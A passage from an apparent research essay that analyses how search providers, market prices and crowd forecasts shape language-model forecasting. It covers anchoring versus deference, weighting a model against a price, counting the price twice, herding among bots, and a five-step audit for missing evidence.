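| At least one search result contradicted it | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

Accuracy was nearly identical across the three services, but all three led to a correct answer on only 10 questions. Two did on another 12, and just one did on another 22. At least one service therefore led to a correct answer on 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best single service. If each service's correct answers had been spread at random across the questions, we would expect about 58 questions with at least one correct answer and only one or two with three. So the services tended to succeed on the same questions, but much less than their similar accuracy suggests.

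Accuracy also doesn't show how much evidence each service supplied. With Firecrawl, the agent got 26 questions right but saw support for the correct answer on only 19. So at least seven correct answers must have come without visible support, perhaps from memory or luck, unless the judging model missed some. With Brave, the agent saw support on 33 questions but got only 25 right. One question it got wrong asked how many times the singer Blake Shelton won the television show *The Voice* as a coach between 2015 and 2023. A search result listed his five wins in that period, but the results around it repeated his overall total of nine, and the agent answered nine.

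Some of the disagreement between services is probably ordinary variation between runs. Selvam and Ghosh ran each service once, one after another, so they can't tell how often the agent would have changed its answer with the same service. *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, a newsletter on search-engine marketing, gives a rough comparison by repeating prompts in ChatGPT and measuring the overlap in web addresses between two runs. The overlap was 0.273 when ChatGPT used the same search source both times and 0.149 when the source changed. The usual measure of overlap is the number of shared addresses divided by the number of distinct addresses in both lists. If the newsletter used it, two lists of ten links would share about four links in the first case and two or three in the second. The source evidently matters, but most links change even when the source stays the same. Most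 prompts didn't change source, so the ones that did may have been unusual.

These are all tests of search results or factual answers. A forecast might depend less on the provider, because many articles usually bear on a question and missing one may hardly matter. But it might depend more on the provider if important evidence appears in only one source. Several pages may state how often Blake Shelton has won, but only one regional paper may have interviewed the coalition rebels.

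Metaculus already has much of the data needed to tell whether the choice of search provider matters. In the spring tournament, DeepSeek-R1 forecast the same questions with eleven search setups, so Metaculus could report how far apart the forecasts were on each question. To separate the provider's effect from chance, it would also need two bots that used the same provider but searched independently. Each of its bots already averages five forecasts, but these can't show how much results vary between searches because all five rely on the same research.

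### Do two providers fill each other's gaps?

A bot maker's post, *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, reports that different web search bots seemed to find many relevant facts that the others had missed. This is a better reason to combine providers than the survey correlations, because it concerns the evidence that the bots found. But a new fact improves a forecast only if it is true and the model gives it the right weight.

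A second provider doesn't help if it returns the same news-agency stories from other newspapers, or if it has the same gap as the first. In early 2025, one question was whether a Metaculus bot would rank in the top 100 of a tournament that was already under way. The bots stood at 277th and 299th. The professionals knew this and forecast 0.7%. According to Metaculus, the bots failed to find their current rank and forecast 81%. One of them did reach the top 100, so the bots got the better score. The rankings were on a web page that changed as questions resolved, so the bots needed to open the page itself. A news archive is unlikely to contain such a page, and a web index may only have a copy saved weeks earlier.

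## What happens when the search finds a crowd forecast or a market price?

Besides facts, a search can find other people's forecasts. Many test questions come from platforms where people are already betting on the answer, and the platform's page repeats the question almost word for word. A search that ranks pages by similarity to the question will probably put that page, which shows the current forecast, near the top.

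A crowd forecast or market price can also reach a model in other ways. Some tests, such as ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, supply it in the prompt. News articles quote it because a sharp move in election betting is easy to write about. A model may also have learned it in training if people were forecasting the question before the knowledge cutoff.

A market price differs from other evidence because it summarizes many considerations without naming any of them. In the invented example of the parliamentary bill, a price of 35% might reflect the prime minister's endorsement, the calendar and a trader's chat with one of the coalition rebels, but nobody can tell from the price. If the model copies the price, its forecast reflects the rebels even though it has never read about them, so the reasons it gives won't fully explain its number.

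Not knowing which evidence a price already includes also makes it harder to use other evidence correctly. Suppose traders gave the bill a 15% chance, and the endorsement, with its likelihood ratio of 3, moved the price to 35%. A model that starts from 35%, reads an article about the endorsement and multiplies the odds by 3 again ends up at 61%. It should have given the article a ratio of 1, because the price already included the endorsement. Only evidence that traders lack or have misjudged should move a forecast away from the price.

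### Deference or anchoring?

A model has good reason to move its forecast toward a market price if the price is accurate and reflects information the model lacks. We call this deference. Anchoring is when a number shifts the forecast merely because it appears in the text, even if it carries no information.

The two look the same on a single question. If a model would have answered 40%, but its search returns a market price of 20% and it answers 26%, either could be the cause. An experiment could separate them by changing only the description of the number and keeping the question, the articles and the number itself the same. The results below are invented.

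| Description of the number | Forecast | Share of the distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 40% | – |
| 20%, today's price in a busy market | 26% | 70% |
| 20%, last month's price in a market with two trades | 33% | 35% |
| 20%, drawn at random by a computer | 36% | 20% |

A random number contains no information about the event, so the move of 20% in the last row is anchoring. The larger moves in the other rows show that the model also considers where the number came from. Judging whether 70% is the right amount requires knowing the outcomes. If the model's forecasts would have scored better over many questions by staying closer to the price, it deferred too little.

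Showing the model a false price wouldn't distinguish the two. If an experimenter changes a real price from 20% to 50% and the model follows it, a sensible forecaster with no reason to doubt the price would do the same.

The experiments below can show whether models would have been more accurate if they had followed the market price more closely, but they can't measure anchoring because none of them includes an uninformative number.

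### What a price added to Bridgewater's forecasts

Alur and colleagues tested their system with and without search, and with and without the market price, on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from forecasting platforms. In the runs without the price, they blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets. The table shows the Brier scores.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
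| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so the model without search would have done better by repeating it. A model with no recent news has little reason to disagree with a market. If the price was the best estimate available to the model, scoring 0.007 worse than the price corresponds to departing from it by about 8 percentage points. The best model in the original ForecastBench test also did worse than the price. According to Alur and colleagues, it had the price in its prompt and scored 0.109 on these questions.

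With search, the system forecast more accurately than the market price even without seeing it, and seeing it improved the forecasts further. Alur and colleagues conclude that access to prices greatly reduces the effect of search. They note that giving the model the price instead of search closed 42% of the gap between the model without search and the model with it (0.013 out of 0.031).

But the table supports a weaker conclusion. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so the price hardly reduced the benefit of searching. This is partly because the model used the price badly when it didn't search. If it had just repeated the price, search would have improved the score by 0.021, about two-thirds of the benefit without the price. On these questions, the search and the price seem to have contributed mostly different information.

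The table has no error bars and covers only 76 questions. On the same questions, the market price scored about 0.022 worse than the superforecasters, and even that gap has a p-value of 0.07. The differences of 0.007 and 0.010 between versions of Bridgewater's system are less noisy but could still be due to chance.

### Do models follow the prices they see?

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 events from Prophet Arena and got a different result. Their models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither. Adding news to prices improved average accuracy only slightly, but it made the scores vary less between models.

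Prophet Arena's result may differ from Bridgewater's because its models get only ten short summaries and can't search further. The events differ too. About three-quarters of Prophet Arena's events are sports, where articles helped less than in politics. Its prices also come from Kalshi, where people trade with real money, while some ForecastBench questions come from Manifold, where most trading has used play money.

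The models' forecasts were usually close to the supplied price, but less extreme when the price approached certainty. Llama 4 Scout moderated its forecasts the most and rarely gave probabilities as extreme as the market's. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above prices of 50% to 60%, but it too gave lower probabilities than the market when prices were near 100%.

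Yang and colleagues attribute this caution to the news articles, but every forecast in their chart used both articles and prices, so the chart can't isolate the effect of the articles. The models might have been just as cautious with the price alone, since language models tend to hedge toward 50%. The prompt also tells them not to "rely on market data alone", which encourages them to move away from the price even when they have no evidence against it.

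The chart also includes only markets that resolved Yes. If the market price was 95%, a model that hedges toward 50% and a model that lowers every probability would both give forecasts below the price. On a market that resolved No and was priced at 5%, the hedging model's forecast would be above the price and the other model's would be below it.

Models that saw the market price didn't clearly forecast better than the price itself. Across all 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the price scored 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. Yang and colleagues also simulated betting one dollar on each market, on the side that GPT-5's forecast favoured at the going price. These bets returned 94 cents on average, compared with 90 cents for a bettor whose forecasts always equalled the price. GPT-5's disagreements with the price may have contained some useful information, but not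 enough to make a profit, and the 4-cent difference could be chance.

### Asking the model to judge the price

The instructions that accompany a price may affect how well a model uses it. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested this on Kalshi's "mention markets", where people bet on whether a company will use a certain word in its next earnings call, when executives discuss the quarter's results. A week before Apple's call in July 2025, for example, the market gave "Streaming" a 36% chance and "M3" a 47% chance. Apple's executives said "Streaming" but not "M3".

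GPT-5.1 made forecasts for 856 of these markets, a week before each call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no news or transcript | 0.264 |
| Model with news | 0.237 |
| Model with the previous call's transcript | 0.204 |
| Model with both | 0.199 |
| Model with both, plus the price as another piece of text | 0.167 |
| Model with both, plus the price as a baseline to evaluate | 0.147 |
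| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% baseline version of the model | 0.139 |

When the price was just another piece of text, the model gave it too little weight and did much worse than the price. The baseline version's prompt instead describes the price as the traders' collective expectation and asks whether it is too high, too low or fair. This prompt closed three-quarters of the gap between the model and the price.

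Kim and colleagues credit the improvement to the model reasoning about the price and revising it. A simpler explanation is that the new prompt made the model copy the price more. The prompt also includes an instruction to "lean toward market price" when uncertain and a reminder that the market is often right. Because the price was more accurate than the model, almost any instruction to stay closer to it would have improved the score. Comparing the new prompt with one that contains only the advice to lean toward the price would show how much the reasoning contributed.

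The model's forecast and the market price were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 markets, and the price was right in 42 of them. Kim and colleagues argue that the model is most useful in uncertain markets, because the model was right in 22 of the 38 disagreements where the price was between 50% and 70%. But a coin toss would be right in at least 22 of 38 cases about a fifth of the time. When the price was above 70%, the price was right in 13 of 14 disagreements.

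The 856 markets come from only 70 earnings calls, so they aren't independent. One of the paper's authors works at Kalshi. Predicting whether a word will come up in a scripted call is also an unusual task, since last quarter's transcript is a good guide to this quarter's vocabulary. A model might gain less from text when forecasting a ceasefire.

### How much weight should the price get?

A developer can also keep the market price away from the model and average it with the model's forecast afterwards. Alur and colleagues looked for the best weights on their 1,610 harder questions from prediction markets, and found them to be 0.67 for the price and 0.33 for their system's forecast. The weighted average scored 0.106 (lower is better), compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone.

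It may seem strange that adding the less accurate forecaster helps. If w is the model's weight and D is the average squared difference between the model's forecasts and the price, then:

combined score = w × model's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w × (1 − w) × D

best w = 1/2 + (price's score − model's score) / (2 × D)

The last term of the first formula is the benefit of averaging two forecasts that differ. Their errors partly cancel, and the more they differ, the more the average can gain. A model that copied the price would have a D of zero and add nothing. A best weight of 0.33 implies a D of about 0.045, so the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points.

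These weights are estimates, and the 95% interval for the system's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, and it's unclear from the report whether the calculation accounted for that repetition. A better model would also warrant more weight.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the weights were nearly reversed, with 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the price (the total exceeds 1 because of rounding). Alur and colleagues conclude that the price adds no information to their system's forecasts on these questions.

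That conclusion depends on which forecasts the report used. The ones behind these weights scored 0.075, the same as the system scored when it had already seen the price. Without the price, it scored 0.085. The report doesn't state which version it used, but the matching scores suggest that the forecasts already took the price into account. If so, the weight of 0.14 shows only that the price added little once the model had already used it. The earlier test suggests that the price did help, since the system's score improved when it saw the price.

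It is also unclear whether the forecasts for the 1,610 harder questions drew on the market price. Their typical distance from the price isn't enough to tell. At 21 points, it is close to the 23 points in Bridgewater's live test, where the system couldn't see prices. But it is also not far from the 17 or so points that the same formula gives for the 76 questions, where the system probably had seen the price.

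### Counting the price twice

Suppose the market is at 20% and a model without access to the price forecasts 40%. With a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.33 on the model, the combined forecast is 27%. If the model had access to the price and its forecast already moved toward it, combining the two with the same weights counts the price twice.

| What the model did | Model's forecast | Combined forecast | Real weight of the model's own view |
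|---|---|---|---|
| Hadn't seen the price | 40% | 0.67 × 20 + 0.33 × 40 = 27% | 0.33 |
| Moved halfway to the price | 30% | 0.67 × 20 + 0.33 × 30 = 23% | 0.165 |
| Copied the price | 20% | 0.67 × 20 + 0.33 × 20 = 20% | 0 |

If the developer knew that the model had moved halfway to the market price, doubling the weight on its forecast to 0.66 would restore the 27%. This is why weights fitted to forecasts that already include the price tend to be higher for the model. If half of a forecast comes from the market price, a weight of 0.87 on that forecast gives the model's own estimate a weight of about 0.44.

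Weights fitted to forecasts made with the price can still work well if the model always uses the price in the same way. But if a developer fits the weights to forecasts made without the price and then applies them to a model that can find it, the combined forecast will count the price twice. Blocking market websites may not prevent this, because a news article can quote the price. The double counting would then affect only the questions where the model found such an article, which are probably the most newsworthy ones.

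The last row of Kim and colleagues' table also counts the market price twice, because their model had already read the price before they averaged its forecast with the price. They chose the 70% weight using separate data, which partly allows for the double counting, but the weight doesn't measure how much a price should count against a forecast made without it. The average beat the price by only 0.001, and the paper gives no error bars. (One sentence in the paper gives the price's score as 0.1441, which would make the advantage 0.005.) Combining the price with the forecast made from transcripts and news alone would be a cleaner test.

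### Old prices and thin markets

A model can also rely on an outdated number. Yang and colleagues supply the price of the last trade, which in a quiet market may be days old. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar for Yes last traded at 30 cents, before important news came out. One trader now offers to sell Yes at 62 cents, and another offers to sell No at 44 cents. Selling No at 44 cents amounts to buying Yes at 56 cents, so the current offers imply a probability between 56% and 62%, not the 30% implied by the last trade. A model given only the last trade can't detect the change, and a search engine's saved copy of the market's page may show an even older price.

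When few people trade in a market, even a recent price may reflect one person's opinion. Alur and colleagues excluded markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, so their weight of 0.67 may be too high for smaller ones. Even that threshold is low, because if each contract pays one dollar, 5,000 contracts cost their buyers less than $5,000 in total.

Whether models beat the market price also depends on how much time is left before the market resolves. On Prophet Arena, several leading models were more accurate than the price long before resolution, but the price improved faster and overtook them near the end. Traders can react to breaking news within minutes, while the models had only the articles from the latest search.

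Some market prices are for a slightly different event from the one the model has to forecast. A search about whether a minister will resign within one month might find a market on whether the minister will resign within two. If that market is at 40% and the risk is the same each month, the chance for one month is 1 − √0.6, or about 23%. A model that copies the 40% will give too high a forecast, even if the market is accurate about the two-month period. Differences in the resolution criteria are harder to correct, because no formula converts the chance that a minister will announce a resignation into the chance that the minister will leave office.

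### When a test rewards copying

Paleka and colleagues warn that comparing a model with human forecasters can be circular if the model has access to their forecasts. Their example is a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023, so a model could have matched the crowd just by copying forecasts it found in its training data or in a search.

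You can't tell from the average score whether a model made its own forecasts or repeated the prices it was given. According to Alur and colleagues, the model that did best on the platform questions in the original ForecastBench test scored 0.096, the same as it would have scored by repeating the price in its prompt.

Copying a crowd forecast or market price is a flaw only for some purposes. A system that finds a good market and follows it is useful to someone who wants the most accurate probability for an election. But a test that lets the model copy doesn't show how well it would forecast questions that have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time.

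Blocking the largest market websites removes the easiest way to copy, but a model can still get forecasts from smaller sites, news reports or its own memory. A tournament can also hide its human forecasts until the bots have answered, but the bots can still copy from another platform if it has a public market on the same event. Researchers could check how much copying remains by comparing a model's results on questions that have a public forecast with its results on similar questions that don't. If the model matches human forecasters on the first group but falls well behind them on the second, it was probably copying.

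A developer can also build in the crowd's opinion without showing the model any numbers. Metaculus tuned a prompt so that a bot's forecasts would match the crowd's, and the tuned prompt did worse in live forecasting. Tuning to the crowd's forecasts avoids waiting for outcomes, which may take months, but it also rewards the bot for repeating the crowd's mistakes. The tuning may also have picked a prompt that happened to suit the practice questions. One result can't show which of these problems was to blame, or whether the bot was just unlucky.

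### If many bots read the same forecast

The problems so far involve one model reading a forecast that people made. A crowd forecast could also become less informative if many bots read it and then contribute to it, though none of the experiments above measured this.

Suppose a platform averages 100 forecasters, of whom 80 are bots. Each bot gives three-quarters of the weight to the displayed average and one-quarter to its own view. The average is 20% when news comes out that would lead every forecaster, human or bot, to say 60% if they ignored the average. The 20 humans answer 60%, but the bots answer 30%, and the average rises only to 36%. After the bots update again it is 46%, and after a third round 51%. Every forecaster has read the news, but the old forecast still keeps the average below 60%. A mistake in the displayed forecast would fade just as slowly.

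The bots would also appear to agree more than their evidence justifies. As with news reports that share a source, n forecasts with correlated errors are worth fewer independent ones:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 80 bots give about as much information as two independent forecasters. Someone who sees 80 similar forecasts could easily mistake them for strong confirmation. Bots that never look at the crowd can also have correlated errors if they use the same model and search provider.

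A prediction market has some protection against copying, because a bot that agrees with the price has no reason to trade, and the traders who disagree move the price. But if many bots read the same misleading article and buy at once, the price will rise, and other bots may take the rise as evidence that the buyers know something. If repeating the price is also nearly as accurate as researching the question, and much cheaper, fewer forecasters may do the research that makes the price accurate.

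How serious this becomes depends on how closely the bots follow the number. The models that Yang and colleagues tested differed widely despite having the same articles and prices, so they were not just copying the prices. But those models couldn't affect the prices they read. A direct test would run two copies of a platform with the same questions and bots, show the current average on only one, and compare how quickly and accurately each responds to news.

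## How can missing considerations be detected, and what reduces them?

A developer can audit a forecasting system by changing one thing about its search and comparing the forecasts. The developer also needs to record which considerations the model read each time, because two forecasts can agree even when they are based on different evidence.

### An audit in five steps

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the questions and the forecast date, and save every text that the model reads.
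2. Run the system again with nothing changed. The difference between the two forecasts on each question is noise.
3. Change one thing, such as the search queries, and run the system on the same questions.
4. For each question, record how far the forecast moved and which considerations appeared or disappeared.
5. Restore the original setting before changing anything else.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a paper on diagnosing rare diseases with language models, shows why the audit has to measure noise. The researchers removed, one at a time, components that run after the diagnosis and so can't affect it. The share of 624 patients whose disease the system ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the model generated a new diagnosis in each run. The largest change was an increase after removing the component that writes the explanation. Without a measure of the noise, someone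 could have concluded that this component made the diagnoses worse.

The rerun has to include every source of variation that the later tests will include. If the system uses a fixed list of queries, running the same list again measures the noise. If the model writes its own queries, a rerun will produce different ones, and the noise will probably be larger. On live questions, both runs should happen at the same time, because an article published between them could be mistaken for an effect of the new setting.

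| Change | Keep the same | What a shift beyond the noise would show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Provider, dates, number of articles | The forecast depends on how the search framed the question |
| Order of the articles | The articles | The model gives more weight to some positions |
| Dates allowed | Queries, number of articles | The forecast depends on how far back the search goes |
| Provider | Queries, dates, length of excerpts | The forecast depends on what the provider indexes and ranks highly |
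| Access to prices | All other evidence | The model responds to the price, through deference or anchoring |

The number of articles matters because adding even balanced articles can raise a forecast. In agentic search, only the first query can stay the same across providers, since later queries depend on the results. A test of the provider therefore also measures the effect of different later queries.

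### How large a shift means something?

Suppose that two identical runs differ by 0.06 on average, ignoring direction, which is what Lu and Zhang measured for a small model. New queries shift the forecasts by 0.14 on average and a new provider by 0.07. Noise contributes to both shifts, but simply subtracting 0.06 would remove too much, because noise and a real effect sometimes cancel. If both follow a bell curve, the squares subtract instead:

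shift due to the change = √(average shift² − average rerun difference²)

| Change | Average shift | Shift due to the change | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 0.06 | – | – |
| New provider | 0.07 | 0.04 | About 380 |
| New queries | 0.14 | 0.13 | About 17 |

With 100 questions, the audit would therefore support the claim that the forecasts depend on the queries, but it couldn't settle whether they depend on the provider. The numbers in the last column are optimistic, because real shifts are probably more uneven than a bell curve, with most forecasts hardly moving and a few moving a lot. If the spread of the shifts were twice as large, the audit would need four times as many questions.

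Averaging ten runs per question in each setting would also help. It would reduce the noise from 0.06 to about 0.02, so about 20 questions would be enough to detect the provider's effect. But those 20 may not be typical of the questions the system will face later.

A shift in the forecast on one question is very weak evidence, because with this much noise, about one rerun in 16 would move a forecast by 0.14 or more even if nothing changed.

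If the new queries raise about as many forecasts as they lower, the wording adds random variation, which averaging over several sets of queries would reduce. If the new queries lower nearly all the forecasts, one of the two sets of queries probably favours one side.

To learn which queries are better, the developer still has to wait for outcomes and compare Brier scores, which takes far more questions. If the new queries lowered the score from about 0.16 to 0.15, the developer would need roughly 1,500 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

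Tao and colleagues have come closest to running such an audit, because they saved the search results and then changed one component at a time. In one comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash either read everything saved so far on a question or wrote up to three queries and read only what a keyword search found in the same material. The forecasts differed by 0.057 on average. They didn't rerun an unchanged version to measure the noise, but two versions that differed only in whether Gemini kept notes were 0.025 apart, and that figure includes noise. So the selection of articles probably caused most of the 0.057 difference.

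### Recording the considerations

In the invented example of the parliamentary bill, an audit might produce this record:

| Run | Endorsement | Committee vote | Few sitting days | Coalition rebels | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 35% |
| Rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 31% |
| New provider | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 26% |
| New queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15% |

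Changing the search provider moved the forecast by only 9 points, which could easily be noise. But the record shows that the model stopped considering the calendar and started considering the rebels. If both considerations had carried equal likelihood ratios, the forecast might not have moved at all. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that two models can give nearly the same probability for very different reasons.

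A model's written reasons can mention a consideration that didn't affect its forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of football forecasts, used a language model to label 1,456 written rationales by the subjects they mentioned, such as injuries, recent form or betting odds. The paper warns that a label shows only that the rationale mentions the subject. A developer can test directly whether a consideration affected the forecast by removing it from the saved texts and rerunning the forecast several times.

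### Why the audit needs an outside list

Suppose the constitutional court is due to rule on the bill in December, but none of the four runs retrieved this information. The record therefore has no column for the court, so it looks complete.

Comparing runs can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same formula works here:

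estimated total = found by first search × found by second search / found by both

If one search finds 8 considerations, another finds 6, and 4 are in both, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the searches found 10, so about 2 are missing. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every consideration is equally easy to find. If both searches favour headlines, they will overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate will be too low. The formula also can't identify which considerations are missing.

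To detect missing considerations, an audit needs a list compiled without using the system's search. One source is the comments that human forecasters post with their predictions. An auditor could collect the comments from before the forecast date, merge duplicates, and check at which stage each consideration is lost. If a list has 12 considerations, and 5 appear in the search results, 4 in the texts the model read, and 3 in its reasoning, most of the loss happened in the search. The auditor could then give the model each missing consideration and see whether the forecast changes by more than the noise.

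Human comments are an imperfect standard for detecting what a model missed. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, most of the written rationales were concise. A forecaster who writes two sentences will probably leave out whatever seems obvious, including the base rate. Forecasters who use the same search engines as the model may also miss the same things. Some considerations in the comments will be wrong or trivial, so the auditor should judge how much each one should matter before seeing what the system found. If the system can open the comment page, the comments aren't independent of its search.

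Another option is to compile the list of considerations after the outcome is known. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) had a program collect articles up to each question's resolution and link dated events to the outcome. They then checked how many of the five most important events appeared in the event graphs that forecasting agents had built. Agents that could search for older articles recovered about 10% of those events.

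The score is low partly because the test is deliberately strict. An event counts only if its description is similar and its date is within a week. Agents with access to the live web, where the outcomes were already public, answered 89% of the questions correctly but recovered only about 10% of the events. Some of the events also happened after the forecast date, so no search made on that date could have found them. Chi and colleagues don't treat their lists as a perfect account of what caused each outcome.

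Tao and colleagues instead looked for the cause of individual bad forecasts. They examined 111 sets of forecasts, from 49 questions, on which the models' Brier scores were worse than the market's by more than 0.1. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, with access to the outcomes, to identify a fact that would have improved each forecast and check whether it was in the evidence the models had. In this analysis, public information missing from the evidence accounted for nearly three times as much of the shortfall as facts that the models had misread.

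In one misreading, three of the four models gave a probability between 43% and 60% that more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, though all four had read that the limit was 226. The market gave 6%. In another case, none of the search services returned the information the models needed. Every service found projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album, while the market gave a 99% probability of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000.

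The three-to-one ratio is only a rough guide. A judge that knows the outcome can usually find some fact that pointed to it, even when the outcome was unlikely. The sample also leaves out forecasts that missed important evidence but scored well by luck. In addition, the forecasts Gemini judged included its own.

Ordinary calibration checks won't reveal missing considerations either. A forecaster who gives every bill a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated if 15% of bills pass, even if the forecaster has read nothing about them. In the same study, the average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market price but only about half as good at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

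### Averaging, and a supervisor that searches

Averaging several runs steadies the forecast but leaves any omission that they all share. If n independent runs search in the same way, then:

expected Brier score above the ideal = (long-run average forecast − full-evidence forecast)² + variance between runs / n

Suppose the full evidence supports 20%, but every run misses the key article, and the runs' forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected squared difference between the average of n runs and 20% is 0.09 + 0.01/n. This is 0.100 for one run and 0.091 for ten, and it stays above 0.09 however many runs are averaged.

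Alur and colleagues got most of the benefit of averaging from the first few runs, and the median of ten forecasts did about as well as the mean. Averaging different models doesn't add missing evidence either. Tao and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four models that had read the same search results and scored 0.219, no better than the best single model's 0.217 and still much worse than the market price.

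Unlike an average, the supervisor in Alur's system reads the reasoning of all ten runs and searches again where they disagree. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the simple mean.

| Method of combining ten runs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor with search | 0.1125 |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 |
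| Supervisor without search | 0.1168 |
| Model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |

Without search, the supervisor did worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues found that models tend to give too much weight to outlying forecasts. The mistake is understandable, because an outlying forecast may come from the only run that found the regional paper's report on the coalition rebels, or it may be wrong. The supervisor can't tell which by rereading the ten explanations, but it might be able to by searching.

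The supervisor with search beat the mean by only 0.0015, and the report gives no error bars for this difference. The supervisor with search had a larger advantage over the one without, but this may partly come from the rule that discards uncertain changes. A fairer comparison would apply that rule to both.

Another result in the report bears more directly on missing evidence. On 3.8% of the questions, or about 19, the supervisor with search made a better forecast than any of the ten runs. The mean can never do this, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 and the mean lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The supervisor has to go past all ten forecasts in the right direction, as we would expect if it found a fact that every run had missed. But it could also have overreacted and been lucky, and the report doesn't give the number of times it went past all ten in the wrong direction.

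If all ten runs missed the court ruling, they may agree closely, and the supervisor would have no reason to search for it.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to make the runs less alike by giving three agents the same core articles and dividing the other articles among them. The agents then read each other's forecasts and reasons before forecasting again. On 375 Polymarket questions, this improved the Brier score by 12% to 18% over the strongest alternatives, including groups of agents that all read the same articles.

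In one mathematical model, if two agents share half their evidence and the shared and private halves cause equally large errors, the correlation between the agents' errors falls from 1 to 0.5. This assumes that the articles only one agent sees lead to independent errors, which can't be true for a consideration missing from all the articles. Dividing up the evidence may help the agents notice more of what the search found, but like judging documents separately, it is limited to the documents already retrieved. Searching with several providers can add new evidence.

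### Asking for base rates and counter-evidence

A developer can also have the system search for the kinds of evidence that the news tends to omit. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) describes a search component that sends four queries for every question, one each for the base rate, recent evidence, the resolution criteria and counter-evidence.

This search is one of several methods that the system can use. A rule chooses between them without knowing the answer:

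- If enough past data exists, it uses history. For a question about whether a number will rise, it counts how often the number rose over periods of the same length, and requires at least 20 of them.
- If a market or crowd forecast is available and clearly differs from 50%, it can use a method modelled on Alur's system, which takes that forecast into account.
- It falls back on search only if the retrieved evidence is strong and mostly points the same way.

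The rule adjusts its thresholds as earlier questions resolve. Across 16 sets of ForecastBench questions from 2025, it scored 0.1839 on average, compared with 0.1841 for history alone and 0.1848 for the four-query search alone. Wang acknowledges that the 0.0002 difference from history alone could easily be due to chance.

The experiment provides very little evidence on whether counter-evidence queries help on the live web. The queries searched only frozen benchmark evidence and historical records, and a fixed formula, not a language model, weighed the results. Wang also didn't test the system with one of the four queries removed. On the question set from October 2025, the rule sent 1,004 of 1,077 questions to history, 73 to the method modelled on Alur's system, and none to search. About 90% of those questions came from datasets, where past numbers are an obvious guide, whereas a question about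 a minister's resignation has no such series.

Tao and colleagues used the same four kinds of query on the live web, and missing information was still the largest cause of the worst forecasts. In many of those cases, another provider had returned the missing fact or the model that planned the queries had never searched for it. Asking for counter-evidence therefore doesn't guarantee finding it. Even more information might have been missing without those queries, but the study didn't test leaving them out.

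A counter-evidence query can also make a forecast worse. A search for reasons why a secure minister might lose office will nearly always find a column that offers some. If the model treats the column as real evidence, it will move a well-founded forecast of 3% toward 50%. The model needs to consider how likely the search was to find such a column even if the minister is secure.

Better evidence supports establishing the base rate first. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, the agent chooses a quantitative model where one fits, such as one based on a share price's past volatility, and searches for the numbers the model requires. A program then calculates a starting probability. After that, the agent looks for factors the calculation leaves out and gives each one a multiplier for the odds. With GPT-5.4, this method scored 0.1225 on Polymarket questions and 0.0870 on Kalshi questions,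 compared with 0.1342 and 0.1028 for an ordinary search agent.

The method changes the calculation as well as the search, so the gain isn't all due to better evidence. The gain was also much smaller for sports on Polymarket (0.2517 against 0.2538) than for cryptocurrencies (0.1257 against 0.1599), where price data gives a natural starting point. The method also makes audits easier by listing every factor with its multiplier, though the agent could still choose multipliers to reach a predetermined number.

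The bots in the spring 2026 tournament showed no clear benefit from most of these techniques. Metaculus surveyed their developers and found correlations with score of 0.02 for estimating explicit base rates, −0.07 for having a model criticize its own forecast, 0.24 for researching sub-questions, and −0.19 for combining several forecasts. The last result contrasts with Alur's experiment, in which averaging helped. None of these correlations was significant, and they may reflect other differences between the bots. With 41 bots, the 95% interval for base rates runs from about −0.29 to 0.33, so the survey could have missed a useful effect.

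## Is choosing what the model reads a value judgement?

An audit can show that a forecast depends on the relevance cut-off or the choice of outlets, but not which cut-off or outlets are right. Developers usually treat that choice as a technical matter. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether similar choices in research are purely technical. According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values may influence which problems scientists study and how people use the results, but should not influence the conclusions. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces one version of the ideal to philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s, who separated how scientists discover ideas from how they justify them and wanted the justification to rest only on reasons and evidence.

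### How sure is sure enough?

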